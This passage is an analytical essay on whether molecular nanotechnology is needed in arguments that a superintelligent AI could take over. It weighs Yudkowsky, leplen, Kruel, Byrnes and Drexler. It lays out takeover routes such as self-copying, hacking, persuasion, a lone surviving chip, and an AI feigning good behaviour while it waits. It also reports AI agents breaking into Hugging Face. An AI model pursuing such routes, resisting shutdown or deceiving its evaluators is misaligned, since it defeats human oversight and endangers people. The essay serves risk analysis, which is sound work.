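MNT might be a necessary step. If it is, an AI would have to develop MNT to gain physical power without human help, and a proof that an AI couldn't develop MNT would defeat premise 3.

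Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) might instead be a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. The AI might find something better, but MNT would be enough. If MNT turned out not to work, the argument would lose its proof that at least one route to catastrophe exists, though there might still be others.

MNT might instead be only an illustration that helps people picture what a superintelligence could do. In that case, removing it would not weaken the argument.

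### Yudkowsky's changing examples

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter allowed for "other rapid infrastructure", so the argument did not need MNT even then. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he claims that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable connection to the outside world could gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure", and he explicitly treats nanotechnology as a lower bound on what it could do. He usually gives nanotechnology as the concrete example because detailed analysis shows what looks physically attainable. His scenario starts with mail-order proteins and ends with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once.

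This reasoning confuses two lower bounds. Drexler's calculations, if they are right, put a lower bound on what finished molecular machines could do. That does not imply a lower bound on what an AI could build in a short time, starting from today's laboratories, which is what premise 3 requires.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a September 2021 Twitter post by Yudkowsky and found no scientific paper that used it. In the discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he now mostly says "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond. Covalent bonds are the strong bonds that atoms form by sharing electrons. Proteins mostly hold their folded shapes through weaker forces, and Yudkowsky argues that machines held together by covalent bonds throughout could easily tear cells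 apart.

titotal replied that living bacteria are already full of covalent bonds, so the new term doesn't distinguish the proposed machines from them. He added that weak forces are often an advantage to a builder, who has to let go of each part, and that bricklayers don't coat their gloves in superglue. The new wording no longer commits Yudkowsky to diamond, but MNT is still his lower bound, because he still claims that an AI could reach a level of machinery above biology. The claim is also harder to test now that it names no particular material or design.

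MNT has a smaller part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI in the book's fictional scenario relies at first on stolen computing power, money, human helpers and an engineered disease. Robots take over more and more of the work, and molecular machines appear only late. In the online supplement, however, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that fast development of nanotechnology is a real possibility. They evidently regard it as more than an illustration, even though the AI in their main story could defeat humanity without it.

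### leplen's objection

In *For FAI* (2013), the materials scientist leplen was already convinced that a superhuman AI could take control of the Earth, but objected to molecular nanotechnology (MNT) as a "burdensome detail" in the argument. Yudkowsky himself had warned that such details make a scenario more convincing but less probable. If superhuman AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and a 20 per cent chance of then developing MNT, the chance of both is 10 per cent. leplen could think of many objections to MNT but very few to superhuman AI, and thought it unwise to make the stronger claim depend on the weaker one.

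leplen also thought that MNT made the argument less credible. Anyone who read about nanobots before reading the rest of the case might dismiss all of it as "soft science fiction", and physicists, whom the movement wanted to attract, were especially likely to do so. The example also seemed unnecessary, because an AI could use ordinary methods such as manipulating people, rigging elections and making allies.

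Some evidence suggests that the example puts readers off. titotal reports that Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement, called diamondoid bacteria "patently ridiculous" and gave them as a reason to dismiss AI risk. Carlsmith, who takes AI risk seriously, listed them among the things that had made it feel unreal to him. The example may also put readers off more now than when Yudkowsky first used it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk to an audience interested in AI risk, Drexler (2018) remarked that people could once discuss advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that the reverse was now true.

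Yudkowsky keeps the nanotechnology example because he worries that if he talks about pandemics, people will imagine a film in which the heroes find a cure. But another participant in that discussion had tried both examples and found that listeners accepted a pandemic more readily. This is very weak evidence, since it comes from fewer than ten conversations, and a claim that sounds absurd can still be true.

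Whether the charge of burdensome detail holds depends on the role of MNT. If the AI must have MNT, the scenario is less likely, because the probability of MNT is multiplied with those of the other steps. But if MNT is one of several routes, each additional route makes success more likely. One of the replies to leplen argued that there were "a dozen" such technologies and that an AI would probably achieve at least one.

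### Judging intelligence as a whole

In a 2010 debate on LessWrong, one participant argued that people should not assess the danger technique by technique. Computer security experts do not consider a system safe just because they have fixed every reported flaw. If Drexler had died in a road accident before he thought of MNT, people might have examined only cyberwar, decided that they could cope with it, and never known what they had missed. The participant argued for comparing species instead, because a chimpanzee that listed every way humans might harm chimpanzees, and found an answer to each, would still be wrong to feel safe.

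Alexander Kruel, a critic of the organisation that became MIRI, replied that this reasoning could protect the claim from any evidence, because ruling out one method after another would never make an AI seem less dangerous. He asked whether the unknown methods were supposed to be magic.

His opponent conceded that it would count against the claim if nobody could name a single method in which superior intelligence would help. But he thought that cyberwar, biological warfare and nanotechnology were all technological races, in which intelligence gives a decisive advantage. Unknown methods deserve some weight, but people can judge how much only from what intelligence achieves in cases they understand. The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out time, since humans needed many thousands of years to get from stone tools to factories.

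### The ship and its boilers

The disagreement came up again in 2023, when LessWrong readers discussed whether titotal's essay should make them less worried about AI. titotal had written that he was examining one proposed method, not debunking AI risk as a whole.

One commenter compared the situation to a woman who repeatedly warns that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. She might be right, but her listeners should trust the prediction somewhat less than before.

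A second commenter objected that the analogy misdescribes the argument. The original warning, they said, was that a saboteur was on board, and an exploding boiler was only one answer to people who asked what he could do. The first commenter replied that if people kept asking and the answer was always the boiler, learning that a saboteur could not blow it up would still be some evidence that he was less dangerous.

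A third participant said that his estimate would not change measurably. If he had thought the ship had a 56.4 per cent chance of sinking, he would still think so, because the argument did not depend on the boiler. The first commenter asked him to imagine the ten clearest ways for the saboteur to succeed. He argued that if all ten failed, everyone should be less worried, so the failure of one should also reduce their worry, even if only slightly.

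The first commenter is right about the direction of the change, but its size depends on how many other routes there are and whether they are likely to fail for the same reason.

### Counting the routes

Suppose an AI has four routes to physical power, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of working. The chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 76 per cent. If MNT is one of the four, ruling it out lowers that chance to 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent, which still leaves success more likely than not. If there were ten such routes, losing one would lower the chance only from 97.2 to 96.0 per cent.

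The routes may share a weakness, however. For example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that slow physical experiments stop every route from working in time, and that each route has a 60 per cent chance if they don't. Each still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but they now tend to fail together, so the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 49 per cent. The effect of bad news about MNT then depends on the reason it fails:

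| What people learn | Chance that another route works, if routes are independent | Chance that another route works, if they share a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| MNT fails for a reason that affects nothing else | 66% | 47% |
| MNT fails, but nobody knows why | 66% | 27% |
| MNT fails because experiments are too slow | 66% | 0% |

With a possible shared bottleneck, the second row is much lower than the first because the failure of MNT raises the probability that the bottleneck is real from 50 to 71 per cent. This makes the other three routes less likely to succeed.

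The technical objections to MNT also differ in how much they apply to other routes. A finding that tools for placing carbon tend to stick together would weaken the case for diamond nanofactories but would have almost no bearing on hacking. If an AI could not avoid years of laboratory trial and error, that would also slow engineered biology and new kinds of robots. The zero in the table is too pessimistic as a description of the real routes, because persuasion, theft and hacking use people and equipment that already exist.

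Kruel thought that people greatly overestimated what intelligence can do. If he was right, a superintelligence would be less effective on every route than the argument's advocates expect, and a failed prediction about MNT would be a small sign of that wider mistake. Optimists about MNT do have a poor record. For example, titotal quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate that MNT would arrive no later than 2010. But that forecast was about human researchers, so it is better evidence about his judgement of the technology than about the power of superintelligence.

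### What the other routes would supply

An AI may need several kinds of power, including protection against shutdown, influence over people, and the ability to build and repair things without human help. The known routes to power provide these to different degrees.

| Route | What it could give the AI | What the AI would still need people for |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and money | Workers, allies, equipment and political influence | Nearly all physical work |
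| Cyber operations | Computers, secrets and control of connected machines | Electricity, repairs and new hardware |
| Engineered biology | Organisms that grow and copy themselves | Laboratory work at first, and all electronics |
| Robots | Labour | Chips, motors and spare parts, until robots can make them all |
| MNT | Manufacturing of almost anything, if Drexler is right | The first steps of development |

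Some of these routes already exist in a limited form. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in a 2026 preprint that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers without anyone telling them to. Neither example comes close to taking over the world, but both persuasion and hacking are known to be physically possible.

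Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, base their argument about losing control of AI on methods like these. They argue that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or gain bargaining power by breaking into critical systems and stealing sensitive information. They also mention Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could offer its own code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world.

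These methods might be enough to prevent a shutdown. But an AI that has copied itself to a thousand computers still depends on people to generate the electricity and replace the parts that break. Rendall and colleagues therefore make a good case that people could lose control of an AI without MNT, but they show much less about whether an AI could do without people altogether.

### Who keeps the computers running

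In a later discussion, some people suggested that Yudkowsky replace nanotechnology in his argument with pandemics, which require less speculative technology. He answered that pandemics could not take its place, because an AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers on. He mentioned algae as a possible starting point, since they run on sunlight and already copy themselves, and an AI might redesign them to build computing hardware.

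The part of Yudkowsky's argument that ends in extinction requires self-sufficient manufacturing, and MNT is his example of how an AI could get it quickly. When somebody suggested conventional robots, he at first replied that existing robots controlled by a moderately intelligent system could not rebuild a collapsed economy, but he added that he rather expected a superintelligence to manage it with the same machinery. If he is right, even extinction doesn't require MNT.

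Kruel thought in 2010 that most of the danger depended on MNT. Without it, he argued, an AI could not make new computers unless the whole world economy supported it. It couldn't just move to ordinary machines it had hacked, because supercomputers depend on very fast connections between their parts. He doubted there was enough spare computing power for more than a few copies, and thought people could stop those by cutting their connections. An AI that could only attack infrastructure would be dangerous in roughly the way a severe solar storm is, and stronger infrastructure would protect people against both.

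His estimate of spare computing power is out of date, since Anthropic alone was running tens of thousands of agents at once in 2026. His main point holds up better, because those agents run on chips that thousands of companies helped to make, in buildings where people maintain the power and cooling.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, takes the opposite view. In an online debate, he agreed to assume that no exotic nanotechnology exists, and argued that an AI could still take over. He thinks a superintelligence could earn or steal a lot of money within days or weeks, break into most of the world's computers, and hire, bribe, deceive or threaten people into doing what it wanted. It could use these people to prevent anyone from building a rival AI and to release new diseases.

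Byrnes's opponent replied that such an attack would destroy the infrastructure the AI depended on. Electricity grids would fail within days, and robots and factories soon after, because modern industry needs constant maintenance and long supply chains. He thought an AI in this position might need 300 to 3,000 years to recover.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, but one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann survives on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips can last for decades if the AI looks after them. The robots could collect more chips and panels from empty buildings and build more robots from scavenged parts. Each working chip would run another copy of the AI. Making new chips would take much longer, but with nobody left to interfere, the AI could use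 slow methods that are easier to set up than those of modern factories.

His opponent had assumed that the AI needed the electricity grid. Once he understood that it didn't, he agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, though "painfully and slowly".

The scenario depends on how much hardware the AI needs. A data-centre chip might draw about 700 watts. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 60 watts over the year because of night and cloud, so one chip would need batteries and about a dozen panels, roughly enough to cover a house roof. Two robots could plausibly manage that. But Byrnes assumes that one chip is enough for an AI of human ability. If the AI needed a thousand chips with fast connections between them, it would have to keep a small data centre and about 12,000 panels working from the start, and two robots might not be enough.

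The experiment also begins after humanity has gone. In reality, survivors could smash the panels, and a cautious AI would have to consider that its attack might only partly succeed. MNT would let it avoid this dangerous period by giving it a replacement for the human economy before it attacked.

### Waiting for people to automate the economy

An AI could also avoid the problem by doing nothing violent for years. People already want robots, automated factories and data centres that need few staff. If they build these, the AI only has to wait until the economy can run without people. Byrnes's opponent expected a successful takeover to look more like this. When Byrnes pointed out that Stalin had gained control of Russia with ordinary human abilities, his opponent agreed but noted that Stalin worked patiently through alliances and never had to build an economy from nothing.

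Waiting takes away the speed that MNT was supposed to provide. People would have years to find faults in the AI's goals, limit what it can reach and train better successors, so premise 4 would be harder to defend. Byrnes's opponent stressed this benefit and thought that limits on what AIs can do inside a company would work much better if escaped copies could not achieve much on their own.

But the extra time is useful only if people notice that something is wrong. An AI that intends to wait has reason to be helpful in the meantime, and people might give it more responsibility because it has behaved well. The danger would then depend mainly on premise 2 and on whether tests can distinguish an AI with good goals from one that is waiting to act on bad ones.

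### Whether an AI that could build it would still need it

MNT adds most to the argument if an AI can develop it cheaply and secretly. A larger project raises a problem, which came up in the comments on *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. One commenter said the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could invent the technology within a few years. Assuming they had an obedient nation to work for them, he guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance of some extremely powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5 per cent chance that it would be made of diamond-like material.

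titotal doubted that so many AIs would cooperate, and expected some of the nation's people to warn the rest of the world. If the AIs had enough control over people to prevent that, he asked, why would they need nanotechnology? The commenter later said that he did not assume MNT would come before takeover. titotal answered that in that case it had no bearing on whether nanotechnology could be used to defeat humanity.

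This seems right. An AI that controls a country's laboratories, factories and workers already has most of the power that premise 3 is supposed to explain. MNT might still matter afterwards, because it could let the AI do without the workers, but it would no longer explain how the AI gained power. If developing MNT takes years of experiments in many laboratories, as the present evidence suggests, the AI would first need money, human help and secrecy on a large scale. The commenter himself thought that if development took ten years or longer, the AIs would probably have better ways of taking over.

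### Superintelligence without a single agent

Drexler, whose work gave Yudkowsky his main example, disagrees with him about a different part of the argument. In a 2018 talk, Drexler described how AI might reach superhuman ability without becoming one system with goals of its own, a result he called comprehensive AI services.

In this picture, each AI system provides a service by performing a task for somebody within limits on time and resources. Research consists of such tasks, so AI can automate more and more of it, including the research that improves AI. AI technology as a whole then improves recursively through many separate tools, without any single AI trying to make itself more powerful. Because one of the services is developing new services, the services together can be as general as a superintelligent agent.

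Drexler gave the example of a translation system. The best possible one would need to understand history, chemistry and human motives, and it might know more than any person, but it would still only turn one text into another. Some services, such as self-driving cars, make plans and act on them, and he called these agents. He thought their goals could remain limited, and that people with power would want to keep the important decisions for themselves. A military planning system, for instance, could offer commanders several strategies with different risks to civilians and let them choose.

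If Drexler is right, premises 1 and 3 could both be true without leading to Yudkowsky's conclusion. AI services might invent MNT very quickly, but they would do so at people's request, and no AI would use it to pursue its own ends. Drexler was more worried about what the people in control would do. He also acknowledged that developers could create serious problems with a less careful design, such as a system with free access to the internet that learned to make as much money as possible.

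The events of 2026 give his view mixed support. Companies do use large numbers of AI systems for separate tasks, much as he expected. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not limit their methods, even though each had a limited task. Companies also have a strong incentive to build agents that can work longer with less supervision, because each decision left to a person slows the work.

Drexler's proposal therefore challenges the argument more fundamentally than doubts about molecular machines do. An AI with harmful goals may still be able to use persuasion, computers and robots if MNT fails, but an AI without lasting goals of its own has no reason to use these or MNT.
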